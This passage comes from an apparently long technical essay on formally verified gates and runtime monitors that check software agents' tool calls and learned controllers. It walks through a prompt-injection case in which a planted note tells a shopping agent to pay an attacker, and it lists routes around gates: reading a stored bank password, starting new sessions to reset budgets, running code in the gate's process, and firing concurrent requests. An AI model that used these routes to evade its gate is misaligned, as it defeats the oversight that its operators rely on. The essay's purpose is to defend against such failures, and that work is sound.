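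Choosing natural numbers can even make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test that asked an AI system to translate a deliberately wrong calculation into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong answer. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. So people who review a theorem written by an AI system have to check its types too.

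### What the repaired gate still allows

`step` receives only a number, so it would approve a payment of 200 euros to a stranger. Extending the check to the payee is not hard, but it requires changing the proposal to a record with a name and an amount, adding a list of approved names to the state, and stating and proving a new theorem.

The gate will pay the same 200-euro invoice twice if both payments fit the budget. Adding invoice numbers to the state would catch an exact repeat, but not a supplier who bills the same work under two numbers. The bank connection can also fail during a payment, leaving it unclear whether the money went out. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in Lean that handles this by recording a reservation before each approved action starts. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays and the system does not automatically try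 again.

Concurrent requests break the assumption in `run` that each step starts from the state the previous step returned. Suppose two copies of the agent each propose 50 euros when the total is 450. Both gates read 450, both compute 500, and both pay. The office has now spent 550 euros but its record shows 500, even though each call to `step` was correct.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents in which real agents overran their budgets, mostly on fees for calling language models. In the worst, a user lost about 2,150 dollars. Khan also tested agents that share a budget among helpers working at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but in none with a lock, which lets only one helper at a time read and update the total. A version written in the programming language Rust did not overspend either. Rust's ownership rules stop two helpers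 from holding the same budget, so a program with that fault does not compile.

When only one agent was spending, a four-line Python counter also stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. The comparison in `step` is easy to get right without a proof, so an office that verifies it but leaves out the lock has worked on the wrong part.

`step` also relies on knowing the amount in advance. An invoice states its price, but in Khan's setting the price of a language model call depends on how much the model writes. Khan's default method reserves an upper estimate of four to six times the actual cost. Even that can be too low for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden text that the usual output limit does not cover.

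### A gate that refuses everything

```lean
def refuseAll (s : State) (_ : Nat) : State := s
```

This gate ignores the proposal and returns the old state. It satisfies the same safety theorem as `step`, and the whole proof is `h`. Two more theorems about `step` rule out this gate and some worse ones.

```lean
theorem step_pays (s : State) (amount : Nat)
    (h : s.spent + amount ≤ s.budget) :
    step s amount = { s with spent := s.spent + amount } := by
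  simp [step, h]

theorem step_refuses (s : State) (amount : Nat)
    (h : ¬ (s.spent + amount ≤ s.budget)) :
    step s amount = s := by
  simp [step, h]
```

`simp` simplifies a goal using the facts in brackets, here the definition of `step` and which branch it takes. `step_pays` requires the gate to make every payment that fits, so `refuseAll` fails it on the first invoice that fits. `step_pays` also excludes a gate that raises the budget by the amount of each payment. That gate satisfies the safety theorem too, since its total never exceeds its growing budget.

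`step_refuses` is necessary because, without it, a gate could pay every proposal within the limit but reset `spent` to 0 whenever a proposal is too large. An agent could empty the account through such a gate, even though it satisfies both `step_safe` and `step_pays`. Together, `step_pays` and `step_refuses` determine the result for every input, so any gate that satisfies them behaves exactly like `step`. But they are about as long as `step`, so a reader who trusts neither them nor the code gains little by checking them instead. `list_safe` is still useful because it covers the result of a whole day's payments in one line.

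Researchers who study runtime enforcement call the two requirements soundness (nothing forbidden gets through) and transparency (permitted actions go through unchanged). A monitor can also do more than refuse an action. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action or insert a new one. Sankar and colleagues' gate comes with an offline search for permitted alternatives. If an agent with 40 units left in its budget proposes to spend 70, the search can suggest 40 and prove that the policy allows it. The lower amount suits a shopping agent better than one paying a fixed invoice.

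Sankar and colleagues also proved that their gate allows every action its policy permits and no others. Even so, agents using the gate completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, compared with 53.1% without it. The policy used there let agents read records but not change anything, and the gate enforced it correctly. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changes, the success rate stayed at about 75%. A usefulness theorem guarantees that the gate is no stricter than its rules, but if an office's rules block necessary work, the gate will block it too.

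### Three ways to write it

The spending limit uses an ordinary program with separate theorems. The correspondence between proofs and programs suggests two other ways to write it.

One way is to prove that a suitable next state exists and extract the program from the proof, as Filliâtre and Letouzey did with division. For the gate, the theorem might be that for every state within budget and every proposed amount, there is a next state within budget. The shortest proof uses the old state as the example, and the program extracted from it is `refuseAll`. An existence proof can use any example that satisfies the statement, so the statement has to include the usefulness condition from the start.

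The other is to put the specification into the type, as `divide` does.

```lean
structure SafeState where
  budget : Nat
  spent  : Nat
  ok     : spent ≤ budget

def safeStep (s : SafeState) (amount : Nat) : SafeState :=
  if h : s.spent + amount ≤ s.budget then
    { s with spent := s.spent + amount, ok := h }
  else
    s
```

The field `ok` holds a proof that the state is within budget, so nobody can construct a `SafeState` that is over budget. Writing `if h :` names the result of the test, and the paying branch stores it as the new proof. This version needs no induction because every state that `safeStep` returns already contains its proof. But each new property changes the type, and every function that builds a state must then supply another proof. With separate theorems, we could add `step_pays` later without changing the program.

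Large projects mostly use separate theorems. The seL4 proofs, for example, are separate from its C code, and LeanGuard's rules are ordinary Lean definitions with theorems about them. The company Cryspen makes a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Cryspen's *verifying a real world rust crate* (2026) points out that a successful build verifies nothing until somebody adds a condition on a function's inputs or outputs.

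Separate theorems also work for programs with loops and changing variables. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* demonstrates this with a loop that adds up an array. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the elements read so far. The tactic `mvcgen` works out what else needs proving, and `grind` proves it. For a loop that pays invoices, the invariant would be `spent ≤ budget`.

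In practice people mix the styles, as the repaired gate does. Its `Nat` type is a small specification, and it fixed the credit-note problem more simply than another theorem would have.

### Would any sound verifier do?

Here is the gate in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

```dafny
method Step(budget: nat, spent: nat, amount: nat)
  returns (total: nat)
  requires spent <= budget
  ensures total <= budget
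  ensures spent + amount <= budget ==> total == spent + amount
{
  if spent + amount <= budget { total := spent + amount; }
  else { total := spent; }
}
```

The `requires` clause states what the caller must guarantee, and the `ensures` clause states what the method then guarantees. The programmer doesn't have to write a proof, because Dafny turns the code and conditions into formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many questions about arithmetic and data structures. Verus does much the same for Rust. Neither tool represents the proof as a program, but both can establish the same safety and usefulness properties as the Lean version.

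Isabelle/HOL doesn't rely on the correspondence either. Its propositions are expressions of a type of truth values, and its theorems are objects that only a small kernel can create, using operations such as modus ponens. Any sufficiently expressive logic can support formal verification. *Formal Verification of Monadic Computations* (Zdancewic, 2022) lists successes from several kinds of tool: the compiler CompCert was verified in Rocq, seL4 in Isabelle/HOL, and IronFleet's distributed systems in Dafny.

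Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, goes further. In *Propositions as types: explained (and debunked)* (2023), he argues that the main proof assistants don't really use the principle. He gives the example of a logarithm function that takes a number and a proof that the number is positive. The value of log(3, p) might then seem to depend on which proof p is supplied, which is absurd. De Bruijn's Automath project met this problem early and treated all proofs of a proposition as equal. But Paulson says this defeats the original idea, because a proof of "A or B" was supposed to record which of the two is true.

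He is right that Lean separates propositions from data, and that most of its users never think of a proof as something to run. But the claim goes too far for Agda, where people routinely use ordinary types as propositions, and it leaves out that Lean's kernel checks proofs and programs in the same way. Part of the dispute is over what "Curry-Howard" means. On an Isabelle mailing list, Talia Ringer used the term for any logic that one can view as a type system, while Paulson used it more narrowly.

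The practical advantage of Lean and Rocq is that they produce a proof term anyone can recheck with a separate kernel, whereas a Dafny user normally trusts the translation into formulas and a large solver. This difference matters more when an untrusted AI system writes the proofs and might stumble on a bug in the verifier. However, Isabelle's small kernel offers much of the same protection, so the advantage comes from having a small kernel rather than from Curry-Howard as such. The correspondence plays a visible role in `SafeState`, which stores the proof with the data, but only a very small one in `step_safe`.

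People also disagree about which tools are convenient. When a Lean user complained that Dafny's solver needs a lot of tinkering, Anthony Wang replied that Lean's tactics do too (Wang and Srinivas, 2025). Butcher reports in *Formally verified CRUD* that writing a web application in Lean, with proofs about its behaviour, was no harder than using popular web tools. Still, a team whose gate is already in Rust would probably do better to try Verus than to rewrite it in Lean.

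It would need to read the conditions just as carefully. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications written by language models. Some of the specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong results or rejected right ones. Other language models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

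## Gates between a software agent and its tools

The spending limit has one rule, but a customer service agent may need dozens. Many of them depend on facts outside the agent's control, such as who owns an order or whether the customer has agreed to a charge. Engineers still want a theorem of type (a), which assumes nothing about the model. It would state that no call that breaks the rules reaches a tool, whatever the model proposes.

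### The path of one call

One example is LeanGuard, a gate that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean. Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. While looking up the order, the agent reads a note planted by an attacker. In the note, the attacker claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and tells the agent to send the price difference to the attacker's gift card.

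1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call for the exchange, and the program that runs the agent intercepts it.
2. Trusted code, called an adapter, looks up the order, its owner and the payment methods on the account in the shop's own database. It also reads a log of earlier calls and any confirmation from the customer. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so the planted note cannot stand in for the customer's approval.
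3. The gate applies its rules to the call and these facts. The customer hasn't confirmed and the gift card isn't on the account, so the gate refuses.
4. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". It can then ask the customer and propose a corrected call.
5. If the gate allows the new call, it records a reservation, runs the tool and logs the outcome.

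A confirmation covers one exact action with its arguments and works only once. It also expires if the relevant part of the database changes. A customer who agrees to one exchange therefore hasn't approved a second exchange or the use of a different card.

### What LeanGuard proves

A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. The gate allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

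```
at least one applicable permit holds
every applicable requirement holds
no applicable forbid holds
no relevant rule produced an error
```

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on disputed orders, and an order's record has no status. A carelessly written program would find that the missing status does not equal "disputed" and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the refund.

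Rules can also refer to the past. `ONCE` means that something happened earlier, for example that the agent has read this order. `PREVIOUS` refers to the last relevant event, and `SINCE` means that a condition has held ever since some earlier event.

Sankar and colleagues separately defined what these rules mean in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. They proved that the gate matches this definition for every policy and history. As with the spending limit, Lean checks the proof before the gate goes into use. The policies for a shop, an airline and a phone company contain 45 rules for 43 tools and take up 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft them from written policies, and people corrected the drafts.

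To get a guarantee about the shop from this theorem, we must also assume that the adapter reports the database's contents accurately and that every call that matters passes through the gate.

### What the gate changed in tests

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They ran each task without a gate, with a gate that only refused, and with one that also gave feedback.

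| | No gate | Gate, refusal only | Gate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs. These counts are minimums, because replaying the runs can't establish whether a customer had consented. As Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, the zeros hold by construction, because violations are counted using the same rules the gate enforces. An unproved gate without bugs would also have scored zero. The test is more informative about the gate's drawbacks.

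Refusals without feedback significantly reduced the number of completed tasks. With feedback, the overall reduction was small enough to be chance, though completion fell by 7.9 percentage points in the shop and rose slightly in the other two settings. Feedback also helped agents recover from refusals, but they still recovered only 9% of refused actions. Many refused actions had no good correction, because the agent had already done the job or the policy ruled it out entirely.

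LeanGuard's search for permitted alternatives could help with some of the rest. It tries up to 32 changes to a refused call and returns the first version it can prove the policy allows. It repaired 88 of 252 refusals that different arguments could have fixed, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method.

The researchers ran the search for repairs afterwards, so the agents never received them. In 22 cases an agent had found the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. That is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right correction may also be doing better on the rest of the task. The proof establishes only that the policy permits the new call, so somebody still has to define which changes respect what the customer asked for.

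### Compiling a written policy

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary prose, and turning them into code by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates this. A language model reads each sentence of a policy and proposes rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then checks the proposed rules against the tools' descriptions. Yu and colleagues call this static verification, but the checks mostly compare lists of names and don't involve a proof assistant.

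Even these simple checks caught serious mistakes. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the 53 retail rules for defects like these. After it merged duplicates and dropped unstable proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

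A rule can pass all the checks and still be wrong. A phone company's policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake when they replayed old conversations and found that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

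They also tested the gate on τ²-bench and counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which makes their result more informative than LeanGuard's zero. For a model with 26 billion parameters, the share of state-changing calls that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline baseline is 36.8% instead of 66.3% if one reads the policy as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several announced changes.

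The airline agent's chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, because it could try a better action after the gate blocked a mistaken one. Retail performance hardly changed. Each gate decision takes microseconds and doesn't require calling a language model.

NOMOS achieved this without a theorem, so much of the practical benefit seems to come from having a deterministic gate at all. A proof is more useful for the cases that tests miss. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass their checks and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Ruling this out requires reasoning about the whole set of rules.

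### A language model inside the gate

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with conditions that the function must meet. Nagini, an automatic verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function meets those conditions. But when the agent is running, a separate language model call fills in the function's arguments from the agent's input, output and context.

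Suppose the invoice office has a function, `allow(payee, amount)`, proved to limit payments to 500 euros. The agent asks the bank to pay 2,000 euros, but the language model misreads the text and reports 200 euros to the function. The function correctly allows a payment of 200 euros, but the bank sends 2,000.

```
proved:   for every p:  allow(p) = true → p meets the rule
needed:   every call c that runs meets the rule
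missing:  p is an accurate description of c
```

If ordinary code copies the arguments from the call that will run, the missing step is a claim about a few lines of code. In VeriGuard, a language model fills in the arguments, so the missing step is a claim about that model. This puts the model back in the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover. The apparent type (a) theorem is therefore a type (b) theorem whose contract nobody has checked. An attacker who can plant text in the agent's context can also try to mislead this model.

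An example in VeriGuard's prompt contains a request to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson". The output it labels correct lists the second recipient as dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the request. If the policy checks this guessed address but the email tool uses a different one, the policy's decision applies to the wrong email.

On Agent Security Bench, which tests several kinds of attack on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four language models tested. A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action complied, did the same. However, agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 40.2% under the simpler guardrail. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal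 verification. We therefore can't determine from this benchmark how much the proofs contributed.

They used a language model because an agent's data may be unstructured, and some rules depend on the meaning of a text. For example, a hospital might forbid emails that reveal a diagnosis. For such rules, it is safer to let the model only add refusals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a product that can do this, because its rules can use a score from a content filter, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If the score appears only in rules that forbid calls, a wrong score may block a good call or miss a bad one, but it can't allow anything that the other rules refuse.

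LeanGuard's experiments had a similar weak point. A language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm an action, and it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations, including one that ignored a customer's payment limit. A real button with the exact amount next to it would avoid this.

### Cedar: a proved model and a tested engine

The rules in AgentCore Policy use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access control. Here is how the invoice office might write its rule:

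```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  ["Acme", "Bolt"].contains(context.input.payee)
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. AgentCore evaluates the rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between data the model can't alter, such as a customer's membership tier taken from a login token, and data the model supplies in its tool call, such as an amount, which the rule has to limit.

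*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS verifies Cedar. Developers model each core function in Lean and prove that the model has the required properties. They write the production version in Rust, then run both versions on large numbers of random inputs and compare the outputs, a method called differential random testing.

Testing the two versions against each other on random inputs finds many bugs but can miss rare ones. If the versions differ on one input in a billion, a million tests a day would take almost three years on average to find the difference. Sankar and colleagues avoid this problem by running the Lean definitions they proved correct, but they must trust Lean's compiler instead.

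SymCert extends the method to tools that analyse policies, for example by checking whether a policy refuses everything or whether two policies allow the same requests. Such a tool translates the question into a formula and passes the formula to an SMT solver. If the answer is no, the solver's output contains a counterexample, which the tool converts back into a concrete request. Torlak proved that the Lean version neither misses counterexamples nor reports false ones if the solver is correct. The proofs took 505 hours, roughly five times as long as the code they cover. But they were reusable, and writing and proving five analyses with them took one working day.

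| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Lean models of the authorizer and type checker meet their specifications | Proof |
| The Rust engine agrees with the Lean models | Random testing |
| The Lean analyses give correct answers if the solver is correct | Proof |
| The Rust analyses agree with the Lean analyses | Daily random testing |
| The solver is correct | Trust |
| Every call reaches the gateway | How engineers have connected the system |
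| The rules are the ones the organisation needs | Human review, with help from the analyses |

The analyses can find mistakes that a reviewer might easily miss. In an example from AWS, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator then adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new policy allows more than the old one.

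These checks don't establish whether the payment rule is what the administrator wanted. If somebody typed 5,000 instead of 500 in the first version of the office's rule, none of them would flag the error.

### Rules about a whole sequence

The Cedar rule limits each payment to 500 euros, but ten payments of 500 euros would all go through because Cedar evaluates each request separately from earlier ones. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can check an agent's earlier calls and add up their amounts.

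Rules about an agent's past actions are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a limit of 5,000 dollars that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers differs by only one word, but it refuses the third. Cedar's formal analysis doesn't support rules about history, so people who write them can't use it to check them.

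AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further limits. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and counts start from zero in each new session. If an agent can start its own sessions, it can reset its budget. A rule also can't cover more than the past 24 hours, so it can't enforce a monthly budget.

Changing a rule about history can also have surprising effects. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to delete file A and then file B. The gate uses the first permission that fits, and each permission can be used only once.

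```
before:  1. delete B         2. delete A      A uses 2, B uses 1
after:   1. delete A or B    2. delete A      A uses 1, B is refused
```

Widening the first permission has broken a legitimate task and made it possible to delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a gate in Lean, with a checker that can prove a change to the rules preserves every sequence of calls the old rules allowed. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved them and none of the 30 that didn't. But a change that passes may still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of emails an agent may send preserves every old task but also lets it send the same report twice. The proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time, so they don't cover simultaneous requests like the three transfers.

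### Ways around the gate

All these guarantees require every risky action to pass through the gate, a principle that security engineers call complete mediation. A proof about the gate's rules cannot establish that every risky action does so. AgentCore, for example, controls only the traffic that engineers route through its gateway. If a developer leaves the password for a bank account in a file that the agent can read, the agent has a second route to the bank. The simplest protection is to give the password to the gateway and not to the agent.

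Shivakumar and colleagues warn that their gate doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code running in the same process. An agent that can run such code might change the gate's records or call a tool directly, so it also needs a sandbox. Shell commands are hard to check even when they pass through the gate, because a single command can do almost anything. LeanGuard refuses general shell commands because it can't determine their effects, which is safe but makes it unsuitable for most programming agents.

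The gate also has to be able to stop a call. When Miculicich and colleagues tested a version of VeriGuard that only warned the agent about a violation and asked it to make a new plan, attacks still succeeded 11.9% of the time. Also blocking the suspicious tool call cut the rate to almost zero, and the agents completed about as many tasks.

### When a permitted call is the wrong call

A gate can enforce every rule correctly and still let the agent do something harmful that the rules allow. Yu and colleagues found an example in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 46.5% of the time. With the gate, no money reached the attacker, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent responded to the attack by paying someone the user had paid before. The gate let these payments through because the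 policy allowed payments to known payees. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs.

Some attacks don't need a forbidden call. Sankar and colleagues tested their read-only policy on DTap, a benchmark that also includes attacks on agents. The success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but across all types of attack, 289 attempts still succeeded. The gate had allowed no calls in 158 of them, and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm was in what the agent told people, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and a gate in front of the tools doesn't check the agent's replies.

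Ordinary mistakes are more common than successful attacks. On τ²-bench, agents with LeanGuard and feedback failed 29% of their tasks even though every call they made complied with the formal policy. Some of the calls broke parts of the written policy that the researchers hadn't formalised, such as a limit on the total extra mobile data a customer could buy.

Better rules can solve part of the problem. In one of the Agenra experiments, an agent had to send Alice a version of a private report with the confidential parts removed. The first policy only required the email's content to be public, so the agent could send her unrelated public text instead. A new rule required the text to come from the program that removes confidential fields. Shivakumar and colleagues found that an attacker could feed unrelated text through that program, so they added a rule about where the program's input came from.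 This stopped the substitution without blocking any of the six legitimate ways to deliver the report. The gate still relied on the program to remove everything confidential and on the company's directory to have Alice's correct address.

Stricter rules block more harmless calls when those calls look like harmful ones. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number may appear only in the bill, just as an attacker's account number may appear only in a document, so NOMOS blocks both payments. Yu and colleagues corrected a rule that had failed to check some recipients in AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. The number of attacks that got a call through fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

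The invoice office faces this problem whenever a new supplier sends its first bill. It can send those bills to a person, though people who must approve too many requests may stop reading them carefully. For regular suppliers, a list of approved accounts is enough to stop payments to strangers. The agent may still pay the wrong supplier or pay for goods that never arrived, but a correctly enforced total budget of 500 euros limits the loss from these mistakes to that amount.

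## Monitors and fallbacks for learned controllers

A monitor for a learned controller needs a safe command to send in place of one it rejects, and it has to step in while that command can still work. A gate can block a payment without doing anything else, because the money stays in the bank, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving after a command is blocked.

### The Simplex architecture

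```
sensors --+--> [ learned controller ] -- proposal --+
          |                                         v
          +-----------------------------------> ( monitor ) --> motor, brakes
          |                                         ^
          +--> ( fallback ) -- safe command --------+
```

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. They first used it to test new control software on safety-critical systems and to update software on running ones, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The monitor checks only the proposed commands, so any kind of controller can produce them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists complex software, neural networks and human pilots as possible controllers.

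The fallback can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. For example, a learned driver may overtake and merge, while its fallback only brakes. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the fallback only has to keep the system safe, or return it to safety, and be simple enough to verify.

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after taking over. That may suit a test of new software, but a delivery robot needs to keep working after one bad proposal. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it while the system runs. They applied this to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

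### A braking monitor

Suppose a learned controller drives a car along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The car's speed is v, and its brakes can reduce that speed by b metres per second every second. Every T seconds, the controller proposes an acceleration a. The monitor should accept the proposal only if following it for T seconds would still leave the car enough room to stop.

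During the next cycle the car would cover vT + aT²/2 and reach a speed of v + aT. Braking from a speed u takes u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, so it takes a distance of u²/(2b). The monitor therefore accepts only if

```
d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)
```

and otherwise applies the brakes fully for one cycle. For v = 20 m/s, a = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 5 m/s², the calculation is:

```
distance covered in the cycle     20 · 0.1 + 2 · 0.1² / 2  =   2.01 m
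speed at the end of the cycle     20 + 2 · 0.1             =  20.2  m/s
braking distance from that speed  20.2² / (2 · 5)          =  40.80 m
distance needed                                               42.81 m
```

If the obstacle is 45 m away, the monitor accepts the proposal to accelerate. At 42 m it brakes instead, and the car stops in 20²/10 = 40 m, with 2 m to spare. After another tenth of a second of acceleration, the car could not have stopped in time. The monitor would have accepted a proposal to hold the speed steady, which needs exactly 42 m.

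The safety proof is an induction over cycles, as it was for the spending limit. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can stop in the distance it has. If the monitor accepts, the remaining distance is d − vT − aT²/2. The test guarantees that this is at least (v + aT)²/(2b), so the invariant holds at the new speed. If the monitor brakes, both sides of the invariant fall by the same amount, vT − bT²/2, until the car stops. The proof also requires that the proposed acceleration is physically possible and doesn't put the car into reverse.

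This is a theorem of type (a), because it holds however the controller chooses a. But it assumes much more about the world than the theorem about the payment gate. On a wet road where the brakes can only decelerate the car at 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m, so a monitor designed for 5 m/s² brakes too late. The invariant also has to hold at the start, and it doesn't if somebody steps into the road 30 m ahead.

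*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version of this monitor that covers curves, speed limits other than zero and small deviations from the planned path.

### When the distance comes from a neural network

The monitor needs a value for d, and a car may get that value from a neural network that interprets camera images. Suppose the network reports 45 m when the obstacle is 38 m away. The monitor accepts, and a tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 36 m left. Even if the network now reports the correct distance and the monitor brakes fully, the car needs 40.8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

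The theorem is still true, because the monitor's decision was correct for d = 45. The theorem covers every mistake by the learned controller, but not errors in the monitor's learned inputs. The perception network is therefore part of the trusted base, like the language model that supplied the arguments to VeriGuard's policy functions.

Engineers can subtract a safety margin from the reported distance. If the network's error is never more than 3 m, the monitor can treat a reported 45 m as 42 m and block acceleration. The theorem then assumes a bound on the network's error, which makes it type (b), like the steering controller theorem proved with Vehicle. Nobody has such a bound for every street in every kind of weather.

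The monitor can also have a simple sensor of its own, with only the controller using the network. Simple sensors fail too, though usually in ways that are easier to measure. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used a small robot whose laser sensor measured distances to within 3 cm but detected only about 94% of obstacles. If the monitor always used the smaller of the laser's and a network's distance estimates, the network could catch some obstacles the laser misses. The network's errors could then cause unnecessary braking, which has its own risks in traffic, but they could never make the monitor accept a proposal it would have refused based on the laser alone.

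### Turning a proof into a monitor

Real machines move in more complicated ways than the car on the straight road, so researchers prove monitors in logics that include physics. In differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, a program can contain differential equations alongside ordinary commands. A typical safety theorem looks like this:

```
assumptions → [ (control; physics)* ] safe
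```

The star stands for any number of repetitions. In each repetition, the software chooses a command and then the machine moves according to the equations for a limited time. The theorem means that if the assumptions hold at the start, the system is safe after every possible run. Researchers prove such theorems in KeYmaera X, a prover with a kernel of under 2,000 lines. KeYmaera X uses a classical logic and doesn't treat proofs as programs.

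A theorem of this kind is about a model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of renaming the file `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it safe, which would not make any car safer. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, addresses this by turning the model into checks that run on the real machine. It derives a formula that compares the state before and after a step, and proves that the model allows every step that satisfies the formula.

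The robot in *VeriPhy* is simple enough for the formula to be short. It can set its speed directly, up to a maximum V, and stops almost instantly. Leaving out some bookkeeping, ModelPlex produces this check for a proposed speed v⁺:

```
(d ≥ T · V  and  0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)   or   v⁺ = 0
```

The robot may move if it is too far from the obstacle to reach it within one cycle at top speed. Otherwise it has to stop.

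ModelPlex also produces a check that compares successive sensor readings with the model of the physics. In Platzer's example, the model assumes that a ball keeps all its speed when it bounces. A real ball loses some speed, so it fails the check, which reveals the mistake in the model. When a machine fails this check, the fallback can still take over, but the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback will work.

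The physics check can also catch some perception errors. If the reported distance falls from 45 m to 36 m in a tenth of a second, the car cannot have covered the difference and the monitor raises an alarm, though perhaps too late. But a network that always adds 7 m to the true distance will pass the check until the car crashes. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensor readings, but engineers still have to supply a limit on the uncertainty.

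### VeriPhy on a robot and a simulated car

ModelPlex's formulas use real numbers, which computers can't represent exactly. Bohrer and colleagues' VeriPhy pipeline turns the formulas into machine code while preserving the proof. It represents each number by an interval with 32-bit endpoints, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the required distance lies between 42.81 m and 42.82 m after rounding and the sensor reads 42.815 m, the result is unknown and the program uses the fallback. A verified compiler then translates the program into machine code.

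The final theorem guarantees that the system stays safe as long as the physics check passes. It assumes that the sensor readings are accurate and that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. People also have to trust the solvers that did the arithmetic in the original proof.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on the robot, which has a top speed of 25 cm per second. They started it 75 cm from an obstacle and gave it a faulty controller that sped it up to top speed as it got close. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

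In their 2019 work on waypoints, Bohrer and colleagues applied the pipeline to a car in the driving simulator AirSim. The car had to follow a planned path and be within the speed limit at each waypoint. This table compares the slowest of their three best-performing controllers with amateur human drivers:

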